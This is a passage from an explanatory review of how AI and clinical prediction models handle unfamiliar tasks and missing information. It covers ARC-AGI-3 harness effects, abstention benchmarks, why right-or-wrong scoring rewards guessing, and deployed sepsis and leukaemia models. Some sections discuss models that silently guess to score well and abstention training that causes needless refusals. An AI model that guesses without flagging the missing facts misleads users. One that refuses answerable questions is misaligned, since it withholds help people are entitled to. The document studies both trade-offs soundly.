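Chen and colleagues describe this as an inversion, in which training goes from helping to hurting as problems become less similar. But with 80 problems, losses of 2.5 and 3.75 points amount to two and three problems. If the trained and original models differed on a fifth of the problems, each figure would have a standard error of about 5 points, so neither loss would be distinguishable from zero. The decline across all five groups is more convincing, but on the same assumption it is only about 1.6 standard errors for the larger model and 0.9 for the smaller one. A test with several thousand problems per group would be easy to run because the pool contains enough problems.

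The distances are also measured only from the 2,000 fine-tuning problems. Before fine-tuning, the models had learned from a huge amount of text, which may well have included problems like those in the farthest group. The test therefore gives developers useful information about how narrow fine-tuning affects existing abilities, but it does not measure whether the models could solve a kind of problem that was absent from all their training.

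In another experiment, similar to the one on hurricanes, Chen and colleagues divided the MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a model on each level. Models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones.

They also rewrote problems so that the model had to apply a false rule, such as a different order for arithmetic operations. Their RL-trained model with 7 billion parameters solved 74.8% of the ordinary problems and 41.2% of the rewritten ones. The researchers call this definitive evidence that the model recites and does not reason, but it still applied the new rule correctly in two-fifths of the problems. They also report no score for people or for the model before RL, so some of the drop may be because the rewritten problems are harder.

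### How far results from small models carry over

A removal experiment shows what happens when a certain kind of data is missing, but not whether it is missing from a much larger model's training set. CLIP failed on many sketches when researchers withheld sketches from its training data, but a model trained on the whole web has seen millions of them. A small experiment can therefore be right about the mechanism and still poorly predict how often large models fail.

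Variety in the training data can also change how a model learns. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested small transformers, the type of network used in language models. They gave the networks a few example pairs of inputs and outputs from a linear rule and asked for the next output, so the networks had to infer the rule. When the training data contained few rules, the networks treated each new rule as if it were one of the training rules. Above a certain number of training rules, they could predict outputs for new rules almost as well as ridge regression, a standard statistical method that suits this problem.

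The letter experiment may therefore have had too few rules to produce general behaviour, and a model trained on millions of tasks may have enough. But the new rules in the regression study came from the same family as the training rules, so the study doesn't show that variety alone would let a network handle a different family. Similarly, training on many weak storms did not prepare FourCastNet for a strong one.

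Judging by the image studies, model size alone seems to matter less than what the data contain. In the distance test by Chen and colleagues, the model with 7 billion parameters gained more or lost less than the smaller one in every group, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Results from small models are most credible as evidence about large ones when researchers repeat the experiment at several sizes and the effect doesn't shrink. Few removal studies have done this, and none of the studies here removed data from the training set of a current frontier model.

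### Unfamiliar games

Tests with unpublished tasks give evidence about current models without access to their training data. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what the goal is, then complete a series of levels. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how efficiently it uses its actions. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and people can solve all of them.

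When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test and 99.9% in another in September. All of these scores come from games that ARC Prize keeps private.

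Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It provides everything needed to solve the game, but the model keeps only the visible notes it has chosen to write from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so the model can continue it. OpenAI designed these features for its own models. The table shows some of Astra's scores and the approximate cost of each run at different reasoning settings.

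| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The gap between the two columns comes mostly from how much of its earlier reasoning the model keeps. It can't come from differences in how familiar the games were, because the model and the games are the same in both columns. Under the Standard harness, the model loses any reasoning it did not write down, and may have to work out the same rule again. A low score under that harness can mean that the model failed to understand a game, or that it understood the game but kept poor notes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can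 do with the tools built for it.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many press reports mixed results from the two harnesses, comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how retained reasoning and compaction affected Sol's score, which The Decoder reports rose to 38.3%. Part of the apparent jump from Sol to Astra therefore came from the change of harness, though the increase on the Standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

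Newer models score close to the maximum on the benchmark. The table gives some entries from ARC Prize's *Results* as of November 2026, along with scores on ARC-AGI-2, an older test in which a model infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

| Model | Date listed | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
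| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The list omits the harness used for each score. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the latest scores should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

These results are strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat what they have seen. The games were unpublished, so their solutions could not have been in the training data, whereas solutions to public coding benchmarks can be. Astra also has to learn each game's rules while playing, and it does so without changing its weights, unlike the test-time adaptation methods for image models. It wrote notes on each game's objects and rules in a compact notation of its own. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the median human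 player on 96% of levels.

But a hidden game can still resemble games a model was trained on, because ARC Prize published some of its games as examples and developers could have built thousands of similar ones for training. The Decoder notes that Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's jump, and considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible factors. The table gives some support to this, since GPT-5.6 and Inkling 2 Small both solved more than 80% of the hidden grid puzzles but less than 8% of the games. Skill at one kind of unfamiliar task did not automatically transfer to another, though the harness may also account for part of the gap.

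ARC Prize says that the games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed, predictable mechanics and clear goals, and it does not claim that Astra matches people's general ability to learn. A developer could find out how much of the improvement came from practice on similar games by training two versions of a model, one with game-like tasks and one without, as Sun and colleagues did with hurricanes.

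## Tests of language models on questions that lack information

Users of language models often leave out information that the model cannot find out alone, whereas a player of the hidden games in the previous section could learn everything it needed by trying things. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

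In a table of patients, a missing weight leaves an empty cell, which a missingness indicator can mark. A question in ordinary language can lack information and still be complete and grammatical, as the dog owner's sentence is, so a model can detect what is missing only by working out what the answer depends on.

The missing information can be a premise, like the dog's weight, or a preference, as when someone asks for the best laptop without saying what they will use it for. It can also be something nobody knows, such as next year's lottery numbers.

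### A problem with one number removed

Take an invented problem. A baker makes 12 loaves an hour for 5 hours and sells them all for €3 each. How much money does she take? The answer is 12 × 5 × 3 = €180. If the words "for 5 hours" are missing, a model can respond in at least three ways:

- **A guess:** it assumes an eight-hour day and answers €288.
- **An abstention:** it answers that nobody can calculate the total without the working time.
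- **A clarifying question:** it asks how many hours she baked and, once the user replies "five", answers €180.

The guess is a form of imputation. If the response gives only the total, the user can't tell that the model filled in a value. A model could instead answer "€36 for every hour she bakes", which is correct whatever the missing number is. Kirichenko and colleagues count such partial answers as abstentions.

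### Longer reasoning about unsolvable problems

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define a missing premise as one whose removal leaves a question without a unique answer. If *F*(*P*, *Q*) is the set of valid answers to question *Q* given premises *P*, and *P*′ is *P* without one premise, then

|*F*(*P*, *Q*)| = 1 and |*F*(*P*′, *Q*)| ≠ 1.

They made four sets of such questions:

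- 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(*a* + *b*);
- 300 school problems with the wrong question attached, such as a story about cookies that ends by asking about pencils;
- 582 problems from GSM8K with one number removed;
- 58 competition problems with one premise removed.

The table shows some results for GSM8K. A reasoning model is one trained to write long chains of thought before it answers, and a token is a word or part of a word. GPT-4o judged whether each response was an abstention.

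| Model | Reasoning model | Abstains, number missing | Abstains, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Tokens, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 46.9% | 0.5% | 202 | 212 |
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 54.5% | 0.5% | 103 | 156 |
| o1 | Yes | 55.7% | 0.3% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 23.7% | 1.4% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 16.5% | 0.2% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

Reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, but mostly did not abstain more often. When DeepSeek R1 was asked for the value of *a* with no other information, it produced thousands of tokens over several minutes and answered 2. According to Fan and colleagues, the reasoning often mentioned the missing premise early, but then returned to rereading the question and guessing what the user meant.

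They conclude that training for reasoning neglects critical thinking. But o1, a reasoning model, abstained more often than GPT-4o on all four sets. These models also differ in many ways besides reasoning, so a fair test has to compare each reasoning model with the model it was made from.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues made that comparison. Their benchmark has 20 datasets with more than 35,000 prompts, and covers six reasons to abstain:

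- the answer is unknown;
- the question has a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since training;
- the answer is a matter of opinion;
- the context lacks a necessary detail;
- the user's intention is unclear.

Seventeen of the twenty datasets already existed. The researchers made the other three from mathematics and science tests by deleting everything before the final question. The datasets also contain answerable questions, because a model that always abstained would otherwise get a perfect score. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high.

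Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size hardly affected average recall, which was about the same for Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models, a DeepSeek R1 version of Llama and s1.1, with the non-reasoning models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was lower even on mathematics and science. With a larger budget of reasoning tokens, s1.1 solved more answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Expressions of doubt often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

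A separate comparison followed one model, Tülu 3, through three stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning and then training on preference data, which mark some responses as better than others, improved abstention in most scenarios. The last stage, RL with rewards for verifiable answers, reduced it. But on questions with a missing detail, abstention had already fallen sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest this happened because the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions.

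The comparison with the original models is much stronger evidence than a ranking of unrelated models, but it covers only two pairs. Small differences in recall mean little, because the judge, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, and the researchers checked it on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which aren't reasoning models.

### Choosing the right question to ask

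An abstention avoids a wrong answer but doesn't help the baker's accountant. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested whether models can identify what to ask. Every underspecified problem in their benchmark becomes solvable once the model learns the value of one variable. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user asks how many are left:

*y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, with *x*₁ = 1.

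The model chooses from a list of possible questions. The only correct choice is to ask for *x*₀, whose value is needed to determine the answer. Asking for *x*₁ is useless because its value is known, and "no questions needed" is wrong because *x*₀ is unknown.

The benchmark has logic puzzles, planning problems with stacks of blocks, and school mathematics problems written in words or equations. The table shows the percentage of correct choices when models get no examples or instructions to reason step by step. The last row shows the results of a simple program that searches up to ten steps deep.

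| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths, equations | Maths, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |
| Search program | 99.8 | 93.9 | 100 | 100 |

To check whether the models were unable to do the logic, Li and colleagues kept only the problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. Accuracy at choosing which question to ask rose for planning but barely changed for logic. Identifying the missing fact in a logic puzzle is therefore a separate difficulty from solving the complete puzzle.

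In another test, the models could solve a problem or answer "not sure". "Not sure" was correct for 41.8% of the planning problems, but Gemini chose it for only 1.4%, Claude for 4.6% and GPT-4o for 0.7%. Giving a model a list of possible questions is also a strong hint that something may be missing. In an ordinary conversation, the model has to suspect that information is missing and come up with the question itself.

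### Results from 2026

All of those models are now old, but later models had the same problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models answered solvable questions well but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified ones. The paper appeared in May, before the models at the top of the ARC-AGI-3 list, so it doesn't cover them. Their high ARC-AGI-3 scores are weak evidence that they abstain well, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that more accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining.

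### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a two-part explanation of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that was absent from its training data. The share of items that occur exactly once in a sample estimates how much of the population the sample missed. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly equal to that share. If 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

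Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. The tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while an abstention or a clarifying question scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading, and only the tenth could give any credit for an abstention. Developers who choose models and training methods by these scores will tend to select for guessing.

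Suppose instead that an error costs *c* points, a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero:

*p* + *pc* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

Suppose the guess that the baker worked eight hours has a 40% chance of being right.

| Cost of an error | Answer only above | Expected score of the 40% guess |
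|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 |

(The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

The same calculation can include the option of asking a clarifying question. If asking deducts 0.1 points for the user's lost time and the model is then right 95% of the time, the expected score with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.7. That is better than guessing or abstaining, but a model can't earn this score on a test that allows only one response.

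Kalai and colleagues propose to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested the idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple remedy: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, it improved the score for every model and every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

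Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of their answers were right, although the instructions set 75% as the threshold for answering.

### Objections to the scoring argument

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but that greater accuracy won't end hallucination because some questions have no available answer, however good the model. Even with web search, right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

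The choice of penalty is harder to defend. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but a wrong dose of prednisone might do a lot, so no single *c* suits both. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its own penalty for this reason. But real users rarely state one, and a model could learn to follow a stated threshold perfectly and still guess when a dog owner asks about a dose. An open rubric should therefore supplement tests that state no penalty or threshold.

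It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from scoring. Tülu 3 abstained less after it was trained with rewards for verifiable answers, which fits the argument well. The earlier fall in abstention on questions with a missing detail doesn't fit well, because it came with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers and gives no points for guesses. The 2026 experiment shows which remedies a scoring rule would favour, but it doesn't show that developers who adopted the rule would end up with more reliable models.

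The threshold works only if the model's confidence falls when information is missing, which is its most serious limitation for questions with missing premises. A model that silently assumes an eight-hour day may be 99% confident in €288 and answer under any of the penalties in the table. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover a similar case, a question about "phones" whose author meant landlines, because nothing in the question or the answer reveals the mistake. The theory therefore suits questions about unknown facts, such as a person's birthday, better than arithmetic problems with missing information.

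### Teaching models to abstain or ask

The easiest remedy is to tell the model when to abstain, which requires no training. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often without much loss of precision, though the researchers doubt that the prompt improves the models' underlying reasoning about uncertainty.

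Supervised fine-tuning adds incomplete questions to the training data, with abstentions as the example answers. In *The Art of Saying No* (2024), Brahman, Kumar and colleagues found that direct fine-tuning could cause needless refusals and weaken general abilities, and that training only a small set of added weights gave a better balance.

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention on unanswerable questions. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap* tried this on two open models with GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The models still gave unsupported answers to many underspecified questions. The paper's explanation is that a model may detect the missing information while reasoning but answer anyway. With GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a question if every sampled response is a guess, because all the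 responses score the same.

One response to the first problem is to discourage the extra reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this helps, which is consistent with the long, fruitless responses that Fan and colleagues found. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) instead trains a model to put a fixed "I don't know" where its final answer would go. A program can then count abstentions by exact match, which avoids the errors of a judge model.

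**Probes** are small classifiers that read a model's internal states without changing the model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that the internal states of reasoning models reflect whether a problem is solvable, even when their answers don't. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a probe to decide when a model should abstain or, in a conversation, ask a question. On underspecified turns, its results came close to those of a system given the correct labels. Tests of the whole system used four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, so it may work differently in larger ones.

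**Training a model to ask questions** requires someone to answer them, and researchers usually simulate the user. In *STaR-GATE* (2024), Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues had a model question a simulated person whose preferences it didn't know, then fine-tuned it on the questions that made a good final response more likely. Judges preferred the trained model's responses to the original's on 72% of tasks. Li and colleagues note that most such methods are for ambiguous or subjective requests, where several questions may be equally good, rather than for problems with one missing fact.

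The value of this training depends on how often users leave out information needed for an answer. Suppose it raises abstention on unanswerable questions from 30% to 80%, but also raises needless refusals on answerable ones from 1% to 5%. The version of AbstentionBench in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* has 8,220 prompts, of which 44.7% are unanswerable. In 1,000 questions with that mix, the training would prevent about 224 unsupported answers and cause about 22 more needless refusals.

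If only 5% of real questions are unanswerable, the same training prevents 25 unsupported answers per 1,000 questions and causes 38 needless refusals. Assuming the model would have answered those 38 correctly, the training is worthwhile only if an error does more than 38/25, or about 1.5, times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true for questions about drug doses but not for pub quiz questions. Developers should therefore measure both rates separately and weight them by the mix of questions users ask.

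## Evidence from deployed systems

Most of the evidence on deployed models comes from medicine, because hospitals record what later happens to their patients. The records in these studies have whatever gaps the hospital left, and the patients may differ from the training patients in ways that researchers discover only afterwards. Researchers do not create these conditions by deleting values or holding out a domain.

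### A sepsis alarm at hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital and published the results in 2021. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's internal documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

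Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis. In most of those 843, the patient received antibiotics in time, which leaves 183 patients whom an alarm could have helped most.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by detecting the order without giving the doctor any new warning. Xi and Shroff (2024), in *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential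 for early sepsis detection*, summarise a later study in which the model's performance fell when the researchers counted only its earlier predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results across evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, built from decision trees and adapted to each hospital's past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the alert threshold separately at each site so that the model caught 60% of the septic patients in the analysis.

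| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients without a reliable early score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |

The first version ran in the background on the same patients and had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better at every site. But a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. With Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch far fewer than 60% of the septic patients in Michigan, where the right threshold was 14.

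The fourth row of the table is a missing-data problem. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, because they vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. In Michigan these were 30.1% of all septic patients, so the model gave a usable alert for at most

0.60 × (1 − 0.301) = 42%

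of them. The AUROC of 0.82 does not reflect this, because it covers only patients with a usable score. A hospital could reduce the problem by running blood counts sooner, without any change to the model.

Wong and colleagues think the model did better at Emory and MetroHealth partly because sepsis already present on arrival is easier to predict than sepsis that develops in hospital. Half of the visits there lasted about five hours or less, which may also have helped. Many of those patients were probably not very ill, so a model can easily rank them below a septic patient. The higher AUROC may therefore reflect an easier mix of patients.

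Even the better version produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

### Schizophrenia trials

The sepsis model kept some of its accuracy in most new hospitals. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) found a case where models kept none of their accuracy. The researchers used two common methods, penalised linear regression and random forests, to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to antipsychotic drugs. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the data came from five clinical trials, each with several treatment centres.

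The models predicted outcomes accurately within the trial that supplied their training data, but did no better than chance in other trials. 2 Minute Medicine reports that this was true for most pairs of trials and nearly all the outcomes measured. Training on several trials together did not improve predictions for a trial left out of the training data.

These models were not deployed, but the test resembles a clinic adopting a published model. Pooling the other trials is the natural remedy, since more varied training domains often help. Its failure suggests that the peculiarities of a single trial were not the only problem. The recorded inputs may contain little information about drug response that holds everywhere, or four trials may be too few to find it. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case a developer with only one trial would not have detected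 the problem.

### A leukaemia model in Denmark

The best-documented case of unexpected missing data concerns chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL), a blood cancer. Many newly diagnosed patients need no treatment at first, but infections are a major cause of illness and death among them. In *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model*, Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues (2024) describe adding a model called CLL-TIM to a Danish hospital record system. Three months after diagnosis, the model predicts whether a patient will have a serious infection or need treatment within two years.

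CLL-TIM combines 28 smaller models and uses 84 variables, including laboratory results from up to seven years before diagnosis. Entering these by hand takes almost an hour per patient, so the hospitals needed to automate it. The same measurement can have different names and units in different databases. To find such discrepancies, the team ran CLL-TIM twice on the same patients, once with data from the research database and once with data from the hospital system, so any difference in the output had to come from the records. The team corrected the translation between the two databases until the risk, the confidence and the main risk factors matched for every patient. This took more time than any other part of the deployment.

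They then applied the model to 1,480 patients diagnosed from 2018 onwards, none of whom had been in the training data. Several of the model's most important inputs were mostly missing for these patients.

| Input | Missing in research data | Missing in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Binet stage (how far the disease has spread) | 0% | 72.2% |
| IGHV status (a genetic marker) | 21.1% | 91.1% |
| β2-microglobulin (a blood protein) | 23.6% | 35.8% |
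| FISH result (chromosome changes) | 0% | 99.5% |
| ECOG status (ability to manage daily life) | 0.4% | 100% |

Most of these facts were in the patients' files, but doctors had written them as ordinary text, and the automated system could read only fixed fields. For the research database, staff had typed them into such fields by hand. The hospital system also had less than a year of laboratory history on average, compared with ten years in the research data, but fewer of its patients lacked a given laboratory test altogether.

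CLL-TIM handles missing values at three levels:

- **Inputs:** for a category such as IGHV status, "unknown" is a possible value. For laboratory tests, the model receives the number of times each test was done, and zero shows that it is missing.
- **Smaller models:** 13 of the 28 use XGBoost, which accepts gaps directly. For the others, a program fills missing laboratory results with the median.
- **Combination:** the 28 models use different subsets of the inputs, so a gap affects some more than others. The final output is the average of their probabilities.

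That average also shows how confident the prediction is. An average of at least 0.58 counts as a confident prediction of high risk, and one of at most 0.28 as a confident prediction of low risk. Anything in between is a warning not to rely on the prediction.

The next table shows how accurate the confident predictions were. Precision is the share of high-risk predictions that came true, and recall is the share of actual events that the model predicted. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) accounts for both false alarms and missed events, and is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

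| Patients | Confident predictions | Had an event | Precision | Recall | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research test set | 145 | 39% | 72% | 75% | 0.56 |
| Deployment, stage and IGHV recorded | 31 | 68% | 94% | 85% | 0.72 |
| Deployment, records as found | 276 | 31% | 58% | 79% | 0.50 |

The confident predictions held up fairly well on the records as found, although more of the high-risk warnings were false. When all predictions were included, the MCC fell to 0.29. Agius and colleagues conclude that CLL-TIM tolerates missing data in general but is vulnerable when key inputs such as the stage are missing. The theory predicts this vulnerability, because stage was never missing in the training data and the model could not learn to predict without it.

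The 94% precision in the second row looks better than it is. The row covers 31 patients, and about 18 of 19 high-risk predictions were right. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 94.1% to 94.4%, which is impossibly narrow for 19 predictions. The interval probably describes the average over thousands of computer resamples, not the uncertainty about new patients. Precision also rises with the share of patients who have an event. If that share were only 31%, as in the third row, the same error rates would give a precision of about 77%.

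The usual alternative to CLL-TIM is the CLL-IPI, a score that requires five inputs. Only 7 of 1,099 patients in the hospital system had all five. CLL-TIM gave a prediction for every patient, but only a quarter of its predictions were confident, so a fairer comparison is 276 patients with a usable prediction against 7.

The simplest remedy is to improve how data are recorded, and the hospitals have begun to enter stage and IGHV status in fixed fields. Where both were available, 83% of predictions were confident. At the time of the report, CLL-TIM was still labelled for research use only, and a clinical trial was testing whether early treatment helps the patients CLL-TIM selects.

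### A breast cancer model that needs every answer

PREDICT v3, an established tool that estimates survival after early breast cancer, has the same problem as the CLL-IPI. In *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*, Pilgram, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to data on 7,563 women from MA.27, a trial of hormone treatments. PREDICT could not give a valid estimate for 23.8% to 25.8% of the women because a mandatory input was missing. Models based on decision trees, which the researchers trained on the trial data, gave an estimate for every woman.

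PREDICT was at a disadvantage because the trial, which began in 2003, had not recorded every input the tool requires. The researchers had to infer some of them, for example by taking treatment with the drug trastuzumab as a sign that the tumour was HER2-positive. A doctor in a clinic could ask the patient or order a test, so the share of patients without an estimate is probably lower there.

When PREDICT did give an estimate, its survival probabilities were off by 4.2 percentage points on average, a large error when only 2.5% of the women had a recorded death from breast cancer. Re-estimating PREDICT's coefficients on the trial data, or training a random forest from scratch, reduced this calibration error to 0.7 points or less. The improvement held in a US cancer registry with 27,064 patients. It held only to a limited extent in another trial, whose patients had rather different tumours,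 so a model that accepts missing inputs can still predict poorly for a different population.

A refusal also has the advantage of being visible to the doctor. If a model always answers, the doctor may not be able to tell which answers are guesses unless the model reports its confidence, as CLL-TIM does.

### When measurement changes and patients do not

In the Danish case, the patients' disease was much the same before and after deployment, but their records changed. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) formally define this kind of change in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*. Let *X* be everything that doctors could measure, *O* the list of what they did measure, *E* the time since the last measurement and *Y* the outcome. In a clinical presence shift, *P*(*O*, *E*) changes, while *P*(*X*) and *P*(*Y* | *X*, *O*, *E*) stay the same. It is a form of missingness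 shift that also includes changes in when doctors take measurements.

The invented hospital that began to test everyone was one example. In the leukaemia case the change went the other way, and results disappeared from the record. Suppose that doctors at the research hospitals order the IGHV test for the 80% of patients who worry them most. Of these, 40% have an event within two years, against 20% of the rest, so "unknown" means a risk of 20%. In the new system, the result is unknown for 91% of patients because nobody typed it in. About 36% of them will have an event, the average for all patients, but the model still predicts 20%. (For simplicity, this ignores the other inputs.)

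Jeanselme and colleagues examined whether it is safer to hide from a model which tests doctors ordered. They used data on 31,692 intensive care patients from one US hospital, where doctors ordered fewer tests at weekends for patients who went on to do well. They trained each type of model once on weekday admissions and once on an equal number of weekend admissions, then evaluated both versions on weekend patients. They scored the models with the C-index, which resembles AUROC but measures how well a model ranks patients by how long they survive. The difference between the two versions' scores measures how much worse a model does on weekend patients when it is trained on weekday admissions.

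The difference was 0.016 for a model without information about the timing and choice of tests. It was 0.011 both for a model that received this information as extra inputs and for the researchers' own method, which trains a network to predict the next tests as well as survival. The researchers conclude that ignoring the measurement process doesn't make a model more robust. That is plausible, because a program that fills gaps with the last known result will use older results when tests are rarer, whether or not the model receives information about their timing. But the standard deviations were 0.009 to 0.012, about as large as the differences, and an absolute difference is positive even if the two versions differ only by chance. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer one method.

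### Looking for failure before outcomes arrive

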